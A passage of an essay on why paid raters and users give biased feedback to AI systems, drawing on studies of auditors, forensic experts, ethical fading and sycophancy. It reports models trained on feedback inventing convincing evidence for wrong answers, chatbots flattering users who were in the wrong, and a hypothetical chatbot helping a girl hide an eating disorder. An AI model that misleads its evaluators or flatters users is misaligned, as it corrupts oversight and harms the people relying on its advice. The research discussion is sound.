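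Since the agents were paid for accuracy, this is good evidence that they believed their estimates. The buyers' agents said their role had shifted their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. They knew they might be biased but had little idea by how much. They could also bet on their own accuracy, and the more accurate ones were no more likely to take the bet.

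The results on pay are less helpful to the case about raters. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a fixed $9, tied other agents' pay to the sale price, and told a third group that the client could reward them with future business. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. Agents on the fixed fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing from it. So the experiment shows that taking a side distorts judgement, but not that a financial stake adds to the distortion. With only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A field trial with pollution auditors in India offers a better test of pay.

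In the third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and some chatted with them first. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Estimates favoured the client by $1.4 million when the agent had never met them and by $3.5 million otherwise, but that difference could be chance (p = .11). If it is real, it matters for AI feedback because most raters never meet anyone from the company that buys their labels.

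Forensic experts show the same tendency with more at stake. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sexual offenders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day workshop on the scoring tools, then returned weeks later, met a real attorney and scored what they took to be part of a large batch of cases. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all had the same four files. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

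Lawyers in real cases can choose experts who already agree with them, so court records alone can't show whether being hired changes an expert's mind. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this point about earlier field studies. A study of raters based on company records would have the same problem. If a vendor keeps the raters whose labels the client likes, their labels will lean towards the client even if no rater has changed how they judge.

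Murrie stressed that not every expert in the study showed the bias. The researchers later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the participants still did not see the problem as theirs. The effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies more on the expert's judgement, than on a more standardised tool. This fits the older finding that self-serving judgement increases with vagueness, and it suggests that raters are more prone to this bias when they score "helpfulness" than when they count factual errors.

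Later results are mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each believed that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. Participants hired by the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation than those hired by the alleged victim's side, but the final credibility ratings did not differ. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference. An earlier pair of experiments, which Otzipka and Volbert review, sent participants letters from opposing sides but did not produce the bias.

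A preference label resembles the final rating because it records the verdict without the reasoning. If raters behaved like the participants in this study, their written comments would be slanted but their labels would not. The older forensic work doesn't establish how large the effect would be or whether it would appear in labels.

### What a paid rater stands to gain

A rater who is paid per task earns more by working faster. Suppose a task pays $2 and takes four minutes, or $30 an hour. If checking one doubtful claim takes another four minutes, the rate falls to $15 an hour. Under motivated blindness, this rater would find the claim less doubtful than a colleague on an hourly wage would. Ordinary haste would cause many of the same missed errors, so a test has to hold time constant. Researchers could give every rater five minutes per answer and require half of them to fill in an unpaid form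 whenever they report a factual error. If the raters with the form also rated the doubtful claims as more likely to be true, in a private estimate that paid for accuracy, haste would not explain the difference between the groups.

Raters also want to keep the work. *RLHS* (2025) gives a rare view of the rules they face. The study recruited people through the online platform Prolific to rate chatbots, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 95% over 100 or more earlier jobs. It removed anyone who finished the five-minute study in under 90 seconds or failed to give a reasonable two-sentence explanation. These are sensible precautions against cheating, but they also mean that a few rejected jobs can shut a person out of later work, while missing a subtle fault brings no penalty if whoever reviews the work misses it too.

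Motivated blindness predicts that raters will have trouble seeing faults in answers they expect the reviewer to like. A rater who wants to stay on the project should have trouble seeing that a refusal is useless if the reviewer is known to favour cautious answers, or that a direct answer is reckless if the reviewer favours directness. Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen raters different things about the reviewer's taste and comparing their labels for the same pairs of answers. Any difference could be plain obedience, which may be what the developer wants under the extension model. Raters who still missed the fault when paid for accuracy, in a judgement kept private from the reviewer, would be showing signs of blindness.

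Of a rater's interests, pleasing the client looks most like an auditor's, but it may matter least for training data. Both answers in a comparison often come from the client's own models, so a rater who wants to favour the client has no reason to prefer either one. The client also generally wants accurate labels, because bad ones make a worse product, whereas a company under audit may want its accounts approved whatever they contain. The danger is greater when one result is plainly better for the client, as when a developer pays for a comparison with a competitor's model or for safety ratings that it plans to publish. Hiding which company made each answer would remove most of the problem for raters, though red-teamers usually know whose system they are attacking.

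All three predictions are untested inferences. The auditor and forensic studies support the idea that people tend to side with whoever hires them. They provide little evidence about payment by the task, and raters may care less about clients they never see than auditors do about theirs.

### What raters miss even when accuracy pays

The nearest direct evidence comes from people who had a financial reason to notice errors. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers about long reading passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge code. The readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

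Each group judged the output of a small language model before and after training on a reward signal meant to imitate human approval. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but people approved its output more often. When the researchers used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers the readers accepted rose from 47% to 70%. With a reward model designed for the reading task, that share rose from 41% to 65%, and for code it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests the students wrote.

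These raters were making an effort. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Noticing an error would have earned them money, so their failure to do so isn't motivated blindness. It better supports a simpler explanation, that people under a time limit can't always tell a good argument from a bad one. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so its role is a guess.

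Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a detailed rebuttal of the study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the study's code cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the part with human judges.

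This seriously weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. The finding about the raters holds up better, because it doesn't depend on how the arguments came about. People who could consult the passage and were paid for accuracy still accepted roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. That rate may not be typical, since the models were small and old by current standards and the questions came from a dataset that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging.

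High ratings and misleading language can also rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. A satisfaction score collected on the spot can't reflect a false claim that the buyer discovers only after the purchase. *RLHS* simulated the consequences before collecting feedback, and in a study with human participants, the resulting model served them better than one trained in the usual way. If showing people the outcome improves their feedback, at least part of the original problem was missing information.

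People can miss even a change to their own verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked participants to compare pieces of text, then secretly swapped some of their choices for the text they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, though they had no obvious interest in overlooking them, apart perhaps from avoiding an awkward moment. A count of missed faults is therefore not, by itself, evidence of motivated blindness in raters. The count has to rise when raters have more to lose by noticing, and it may already start so high that it has little room to rise.

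### Users who rate advice about themselves

Users rate answers to their own questions, so their self-image is part of what they are rating, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Chandna and colleagues treat user feedback as importantly different from that of paid raters, and accept that optimising for users has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

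Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or did, even when the user is wrong. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined Anthropic's human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. In a separate test with common misconceptions, people usually preferred a truthful correction to a well-written answer that endorsed the mistake. They did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot, which suggests that difficulty in judging accuracy was at least part of the cause. The models in the study are now several generations old, but the finding about people doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

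Moral questions about one's own conduct are a better test, because most people can judge them without special knowledge. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that every one of these writers was. On average, eleven AI models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes an example from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

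Cheng and colleagues then measured how people respond to this kind of advice. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found the writer at fault. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to affirm people's actions or not to.

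In both experiments, people who got the flattering version rated its quality about 9% higher, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they had been right, by two points in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, so users had fewer reminders of what they might have done wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total.

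This is direct evidence that ratings favour flattering advice, including advice that most outside readers would call wrong. Each participant in these two experiments saw only one kind of advice, so the ratings are closer to the thumbs-up a chatbot user gives a single answer than to preference labels. A user who saw both kinds side by side might find the flattery more obvious, or might enjoy it more by contrast.

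On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

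The episode is the best available evidence that the problem can reach a widely used product, but it is limited evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether the user overlooked a fault or just enjoyed a friendly reply.

### Warmth, persuasion or self-protection

Users may rate flattering answers highly because they like being treated kindly, rather than because of motivated blindness. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by writing some replies in a human-like style and others in a machine-like one, and the effects of flattery held in both. But a human-like tone is not the same as kindness, and taking someone's side is itself kind. A better comparison would be an answer that is affectionate and patient but still tells the user to apologise. If users rated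 that answer as highly as the flattering one, warmth would explain most of the result.

Raters' inability to judge accuracy explains less here than it does for the reading passages, because ordinary Reddit readers had reached a verdict on the imagined disputes without any expertise. The real conflicts are harder to assess, since the researchers deliberately asked participants to recall ambiguous ones. Some of those participants may well have been in the right, in which case the chatbot was correct to affirm them and deserved a high rating.

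Persuasion is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. The flattering replies convinced people that they had acted well, and people naturally think an argument is good when it has just convinced them, even if they have no wish to protect their self-image. The two explanations predict different ratings from users who come to accept that they owe an apology. If persuasion alone explains the ratings, these users should rate the critical answer as highly as users convinced by the flattering answer rate that one. If motivated blindness affects the ratings, the critical answer should still score lower.

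The published numbers are also weak evidence against self-protection. If people preferred flattery because it protected their self-image, the preference should have been larger among those who discussed a real conflict from their own lives than among those who imagined one. It was about 9% in both experiments, and the estimated difference in rating points was slightly smaller for the real conflicts (0.46 against 0.64). The comparison is rough, since participants who imagined a conflict read a single reply about a clear-cut case, while those with real conflicts had a long conversation about an ambiguous one. The first group had also been asked to take the user's perspective, which may be enough to make people defensive.

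A cleaner experiment would keep the conversations the same and change only who rates them. One group would discuss their own conflicts with a chatbot and rate its advice. Strangers to everyone involved would then read the same conversations and rate the advice, so both groups would see the same warmth and arguments. If the people whose conduct was in question rated flattering advice higher than the strangers did, and the gap shrank or reversed for critical advice, then the stake itself would be affecting the ratings.

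## Ethical fading: when guidelines and quality checks replace the moral question

A rater can fail to see a fault as a moral matter even when they gain nothing by missing it. Suppose a chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old how to hide from her parents that she has stopped eating. The rater reads the reply carefully and looks for a matching rule. The guidelines on self-injury mention cutting and overdoses but not food, so the rater marks the reply as acceptable, even though they would be appalled to hear a neighbour give the same advice.

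Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) named this kind of lapse in *Ethical Fading*. They argue that ethics training does little to prevent it, because people who see a decision as a business or legal matter never think to apply the principles they were taught.

In Tenbrunsel and Messick's explanation, something in the surroundings, such as a monitoring system, prompts people to deceive themselves about what is at stake. They then become less likely to see the decision as an ethical one (to adopt an "ethical decision frame") and more likely to behave badly. Tenbrunsel and Messick leave open whether the self-deception is conscious.

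A rater might also think, "This could hurt her, but the client wrote the rules." Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, calls this moral disengagement, because the person recognises the problem and then explains it away. In ethical fading, the person never notices the problem. A rater in either state would give the girl's reply the same label. The theories also overlap, since both Tenbrunsel and Messick's account of fading and the psychologist Albert Bandura's list of ways to disengage include euphemism.

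### Four things that help the moral side disappear

Tenbrunsel and Messick name four "enablers" of self-deception, and euphemism is the first. Companies call improper accounting "aggressive", and armies call civilian deaths "collateral damage". Rating guidelines are full of similar language because their categories need short names. A guideline might read, "Tag wellness deviations as P3." By the end of a shift, a rater may think of a girl who has stopped eating as one of forty P3s.

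Wording affects behaviour. Rees and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in one called "community", although the payoffs were identical. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports experiments in which 3,081 people judged bribery and fraud as onlookers. This is closer to a rater's position, since raters mostly judge conduct that isn't their own. But a softer word can make an offence seem less serious without stopping anyone from seeing it as an offence, so this evidence only partly supports fading.

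Tenbrunsel and Messick describe the slippery slope as a combination of numbing through repetition and a gradual drift like the moral seduction of auditors. A guideline such as "Where a case is unclear, follow decisions from earlier batches" encourages the drift, because a reply can pass if it is only slightly worse than the last one that did. Raters can become numb under any guideline, because few jobs are as repetitive as rating.

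The third enabler is a mistaken view of who caused what. People tend to blame individuals and overlook the system around them, shift blame away from themselves, and judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. Raters might be told, "Flag a response only if you are certain. Yours is one of five ratings, and the client makes the final decision." All of this may be true and sensible, but it also turns a missed harm into an omission and gives each rater a reason to think that somebody else will catch the problem. Most raters see only a small piece of a larger task, and Rees and colleagues add that people in this position have little chance to see what their work leads to.

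Finally, people are limited to their own perspective, so when they try to imagine another person's experience, they imagine what they themselves would feel. A rater told to "choose the response a typical user would prefer" has to do this, and one who has never had trouble with food may picture a typical user who would find the advice to the girl merely odd. This enabler fits the theory least well, because the rater's error comes from not knowing enough about the user and could happen to someone who was thinking hard about the ethics.

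The 2004 paper assembled these enablers from earlier research and did not test them together. Fifteen years later, Rees and colleagues still described fading as a possible but unconfirmed explanation for known results. How much any of the four enablers affects raters has not been tested and can only be inferred.

### Penalties, losses and business decisions

The best-known experiments on decision frames predate the theory. In Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, participants chose between cooperating and serving their own interests. In two of the three studies, they cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than under no penalties. According to *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, a newspaper article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement broke it more often than those who faced no fine.

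The researchers also asked people what kind of decision they thought they were making. Most called it an ethical decision when there was no surveillance and a business decision when there was. Those who saw an ethical decision cooperated more. Tenbrunsel, quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), describes a similar comparison in which more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision through an ethical frame, but only about 44% did when they saw the same decision through a business frame. If those people were not assigned a frame, some of the gap may exist because cooperative people more readily see a decision as an ethical one.

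A study of day-care centres found something similar outside the laboratory. Some centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and by the end they had roughly twice as many late pick-ups as centres without a fine, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ethical Fading*. The researchers suggested that parents had stopped feeling guilty and begun to treat the fine as a price. But parents also learned from the fine that nothing worse than a small payment would happen to them, and that alone could have encouraged lateness.

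Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, tested which penalties keep people seeing a decision as a matter of ethics. The 480 participants, recruited online, played managers deciding whether to obey a costly rule. In one version, adapted from the 1999 research, they ran a plant and had to decide how much to use its pollution controls. When the penalty for a violation fell on the manager personally, participants were more likely to see the decision as a matter of ethics, and to comply, if they would have to admit fault as well as pay than if they would only have to pay.

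Participants could break the rule, meet its minimum terms, or go further and remove the pollution entirely. Those who expected a violation to damage their relationships or reputation complied more often and more fully. Those who expected to lose money also complied more often, but were less likely to go beyond the minimum. These are correlations from a doctoral dissertation, and the participants were only imagining the job. Still, they suggest that raters who lose pay for failing a check will do no more than the check requires.

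The wording of a penalty may also matter. In *Bounded Ethicality*, Kern and Chugh (2009) described the same odds to some people as a 25% chance of gaining something and to others as a 75% chance of losing it. In the first of three experiments, 55 students rated how likely they were to hire a consultant to get inside information about a competitor. The average was 4.66 out of 7 with the loss wording and 3.77 with the gain wording. In the second, 92 business students negotiated a property sale in pairs, and the buyers' agents had been told to conceal their client's plan to build a hotel. About 65% of the agents who had read the loss wording lied about or misrepresented the plan, compared with 33% of those who had read the gain wording.

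The third experiment added time pressure. Ninety-three people imagined selling a stereo before a trip and rated how likely they were to invent a rival offer. Among those told to answer on instinct, the average rating was 5.46 with the loss wording and 3.88 with the gain wording. Among those told to take their time, the wording made no significant difference, although they took only 13.3 seconds on average, compared with 10.2 for the instinct group.

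The samples were small. On a conventional test, the result of the first experiment falls just short of statistical significance, and the interaction with time pressure in the third barely reaches it. People who invent a rival offer also know that it doesn't exist, so the experiments are better evidence of ordinary dishonesty than of fading. They are still relevant to a common arrangement in rating work, in which a rater with a timer on the screen reads that they will lose a bonus if their accuracy drops below some level. If the finding applies there, that rater should cut more corners than one who reads that they can earn the bonus, and removing the timer should shrink the difference.

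Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) addressed the main weakness of the 1999 studies by assigning the frames. In *It's Just Business*, they led some participants to think about a situation in business terms and others in ethical terms, and found that the frame affected how much participants misrepresented the facts. In a pretest with 100 people, those in the business frame wrote more about costs and benefits, while those in the ethical frame wrote more about other people and in more abstract terms. Changing these ways of thinking directly could strengthen or weaken the frame's effect on misrepresentation.

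A negative result reported in a footnote of *It's Just Business* deserves more attention. The researchers had expected the business frame to make people think more about themselves, but their early studies found no sign of it. Rees and Tenbrunsel's own 2019 account of fading relies heavily on people becoming absorbed in themselves. If the later result is right, a rater whose moral concern has faded need not be selfish, and may just be thinking about categories and scores instead of the girl.

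### What will the checker accept?

Suppose a rater's pay depends on matching the expected answers on check items and the labels of other raters. Under the guidelines, the rater is supposed to judge whether a response is harmful, but their income depends on giving the answer the checker will accept. If ethical fading occurs, raters will gradually shift from judging harm to predicting the accepted answer, while still believing they are judging harm.

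The 1999 experiments also suggest that occasional checks with small penalties could be worse than no checks. Such checks would lead raters to treat the task as a business decision without giving them much reason to be careful. Frequent checks with large penalties should restore raters' effort, but only on the points the checks cover.

An example with invented numbers shows why a vendor might not notice. Suppose the guidelines give the right answer for 80% of a batch of responses and the wrong one for the other 20%, such as the advice to the girl. Raters who judge harm for themselves are right 85% of the time, whether or not the guidelines are, and their errors are independent. Two of these raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases.

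Now the vendor ties raters' pay to their performance on check items, whose answers come from the guidelines. Raters learn to predict the guideline answer correctly 95% of the time, so they agree with one another in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. Their accuracy rises to 95% on the 80% of cases where the guidelines are right, but falls to 5% on the other 20%.

| | Raters judge harm themselves | Raters predict the checker |
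|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Label matches the guidelines | 71% | 95% |
| Single label is right | 85% | 77% |
| Majority of five raters is right | 97% | 80% |

Both of the vendor's measures have improved, but the labels have got worse. The damage is greatest in the last row, because all five raters have now learned the same error from the guidelines.

The arithmetic is the same whether raters have stopped seeing the harm or see it and keep quiet to protect their pay. An experiment could separate the two by giving all raters the same guidelines and time, but making pay depend on check items for only half of them. After each label, the researchers would ask an open question, such as what the user might do next. If the answers didn't affect pay, raters who had knowingly kept quiet could easily describe the danger to the girl. Raters affected by fading should mention it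 less often than those on fixed pay.

### Evidence from data work

Nobody appears to have run that experiment. Researchers have shown, however, that instructions strongly influence labels. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. Each participant received one of several definitions at random. For bias in language, the average rating was 3.77 among participants given a definition about word choice and 2.97 among those given one about demeaning labels. The differences were smaller for the other three kinds of bias. The participants rated journalism, not AI output, so even this is transferred evidence, though the task is very similar.

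Obedience is enough to explain the result, since people who receive different definitions ought to give different ratings, and the study set no correct answer that they had to match. The study does show how easily whoever writes a guideline can move the average judgement of hundreds of people on a morally loaded subject. It also found no sign of numbing. Participants spent 41% less time on the sixth article than on the first, but their ratings did not drift. However, six articles is far fewer than paid raters usually handle in a shift.

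Other studies support this. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) had online workers mark the important words in a text and found that different instructions produced quite different results. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 language datasets for which workers had written examples. The workers had reproduced patterns from the sample answers, which raised the worry that models were learning "the dataset creator's instructions, rather than the task". Neither result required any moral failing by the workers. People who copy a pattern without being asked will presumably also copy one that their pay depends on.

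Fieldwork addresses deference more directly. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed and interviewed workers at two image-labelling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that the priorities of clients and managers tightly constrained how workers interpreted the data, and that workers largely took this for granted. These workers seem to have been asking what the client would accept. But fieldwork can't show how they would have labelled the images with no client to satisfy, and someone who accepts a client's categories as part of the job may still notice what is wrong with them.

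Interviews may also miss ethical fading. Rees and colleagues argue that people think about their values when they predict what they will do and when they look back on it, and lose sight of those values mainly while acting. A rater who says in an interview that safety always comes first could be sincere and still have spent the morning matching P3s.

When a paper reports high agreement among raters but leaves out their instructions, readers can't tell whether the raters agreed about the world or about the guidelines. Many papers leave the instructions out. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined 74 machine-learning papers and found that 35 gave too little information to determine what instructions the raters had received.

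### The case for fixed rules

Guidelines exist partly because raters' own moral judgement can be poor. A rater who dislikes a religion may see harm in any friendly answer about it, and one who finds a dialect coarse may see aggression in ordinary speech. Vague standards allow such bias, as they did among the forensic experts. Rules also let a buyer find out what went wrong and correct it, since a bad sentence in a guideline is much easier to correct than the private opinions of a thousand people.

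Raters often want more guidance. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) surveyed 298 professional annotators at five companies, and they named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor data. Most wanted their employers to put more time and money into instructions. Medical images usually raise fewer moral questions than conversations do, but a rater guessing what "harmful" means has the same complaint about poor instructions.

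Wessel and colleagues offer some support for rules as well. When participants had a definition in front of them, their politics and attitudes to gender had almost no effect on their ratings, which the researchers estimated at less than a tenth of a point. The study had no group without a definition, so it can't show that the definitions kept prejudice out. Politics may not have mattered much to begin with. Agreement among raters using the same definition was low, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and longer definitions raised it only slightly.

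Which side is right depends on how often the rules fail. In the invented example, rules make a single label more accurate if they give the wrong answer in fewer than one case in nine. If five raters vote, the limit drops to about one in forty, because voting already removes most of the random errors that rules would prevent. Voting may not remove errors caused by prejudice, because most of the raters may share it. With a large enough panel, rules improve accuracy only if they cause fewer errors than the raters' shared prejudices.

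The answer depends on the task. A rule should work well for slurs or instructions for building a weapon, because its author can say in advance what to look for and raters' feelings about the people involved might mislead them. Under what Coyne calls the extension model, the developer may even want raters to set their own views aside completely. But the developer presumably didn't want the girl to receive that advice, and left food out of the guidelines only because nobody thought of it. Only a rater who is still asking whether the reply could hurt her is likely to notice the problem.

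## What people do when they know they are training a machine

Raters usually know that their labels will shape how a machine behaves, and knowing this could change the labels they give. Two groups of researchers have studied people who knew they were training a machine, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people got a machine to cheat for them when they would probably not have cheated themselves. In the other, people gave up money to teach a machine to be fair. None of the participants compared chatbot answers, so applying these results to raters is an inference, though the tasks are closer to rating than auditing is.

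### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

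The first study randomly divided 597 people between four ways of reporting.

| How people reported | What a full cheat had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Entered each number themselves | Enter a six every time | 95% |
| Wrote rules for a machine | Tell it to report a six for every face of the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three datasets to train a machine | Pick the dataset in which every report was a six | about 50% |
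| Set a machine's goal on a seven-position dial | Turn it from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, gave almost the same percentages. Participants could choose whether to use the machine, and about half did, so the study's figures for the machine describe only those who wanted to use it.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people pass up profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows a 1, report a 6" can hardly avoid noticing the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall among people who wrote explicit rules, but it did. This suggests that lying is easier when something else carries out the lie, even when the instructions are clear.

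Whether people are instructing a machine may matter less than how vague their instructions can be. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a chatbot and once for a human assistant. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, which was similar to the share when people set explicit rules. There was no clear difference between the chatbot and the human. When the researchers repeated the study with a tax return, people asked the chatbot to cheat slightly more, intending it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for the human.

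Of the four methods, choosing a dataset is the closest to supplying training data. It still differs considerably from rating, because participants made a single choice between ready-made datasets and the machine then earned money for them. In a supplementary study that is more like a comparison task, participants saw how various agents had reported past die rolls and chose one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose completely dishonest ones more often when the agents were machines. Raters who give preference labels also choose between samples of behaviour without giving a reason. But these participants, too, were choosing an agent that would make money for them, which few paid raters do.

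Random choice may account for some of the apparent honesty in these experiments. Participants counted as honest only if they picked one particular dataset out of three, or one position on the dial out of seven. People choosing at random would have looked honest 33% of the time with the datasets and 14% with the dial, which is almost exactly the rate observed for the dial. But chance can't explain the whole result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, while chance would have put only a sixth of them there. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. Still, nobody should read 15% or 50% as a forecast of how many raters will be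 honest.

Participants may also have taken the dial as permission. A researcher who offers a setting called "maximize profit" seems to be saying profit is an acceptable goal. The result held with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels give the same impression. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about emotions such as guilt and found no pattern they could interpret, so the participants' feelings don't clearly support the moral-cost explanation.

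It is also doubtful that this is bounded ethicality, given the dispute over how aware people are of such choices. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each dataset, the most common answers were correct, so most people who picked the dataset full of sixes probably knew what they would get. They look more like the participants in the dictator game who preferred not to learn how their choice affected the other player, because they too used an available excuse.

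### Paying to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had participants respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Each proposal gave the participant between $1 and $6. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session with higher bonuses. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder.

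Among the 213 people analyzed in the first experiment, those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, than the control group did. The two groups treated fair offers alike. The people training the AI may have acted out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would pay them more in the later session. The second experiment therefore added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group and did not differ detectably from people who expected to face the AI themselves. The published test results imply a gap from the control group of roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

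However, rejecting every unfair offer cost a participant only about five cents on average, because the researchers paid 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might care less about training a fair AI if more money were at stake. They also note that people who trained an AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them.

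In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the effect across five studies and found that it outlasted the training. Participants who came back two or three days later played much as they had before, although the researchers had told them they were no longer training anything, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The effect also appeared without the webcam picture, so a feeling of being watched probably doesn't explain it. Treiman and colleagues concluded that rejecting unfair offers had become a habit. A simpler possibility is that people remembered the minimum they had settled on, say $4, and saw no reason to change it.

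The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected the offers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool cautioned that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes an experiment in which self-interest and fairness favoured different choices. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers, and in a later session either they or other people would make offers to it. Those who expected to make the later offers themselves had a financial reason to accept low offers during training, since this earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and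 colleagues took this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train AI. The result is good evidence that participants weren't maximising their earnings, but weaker evidence about how fast they were thinking, because someone can also reject an unfair offer on a carefully considered principle.

### Why one machine learned to cheat and the other to be fair

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. In the ultimatum game, everyone made the same kind of choice but only some knew it would train an AI, which isolates the effect of knowing. In the die-roll task, the people who used a machine also had a different way of answering from those who didn't, so the results can't isolate that effect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 paper, finds that in earlier work, handing decisions to AI similarly encouraged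 cooperation under some conditions and dishonesty under others.

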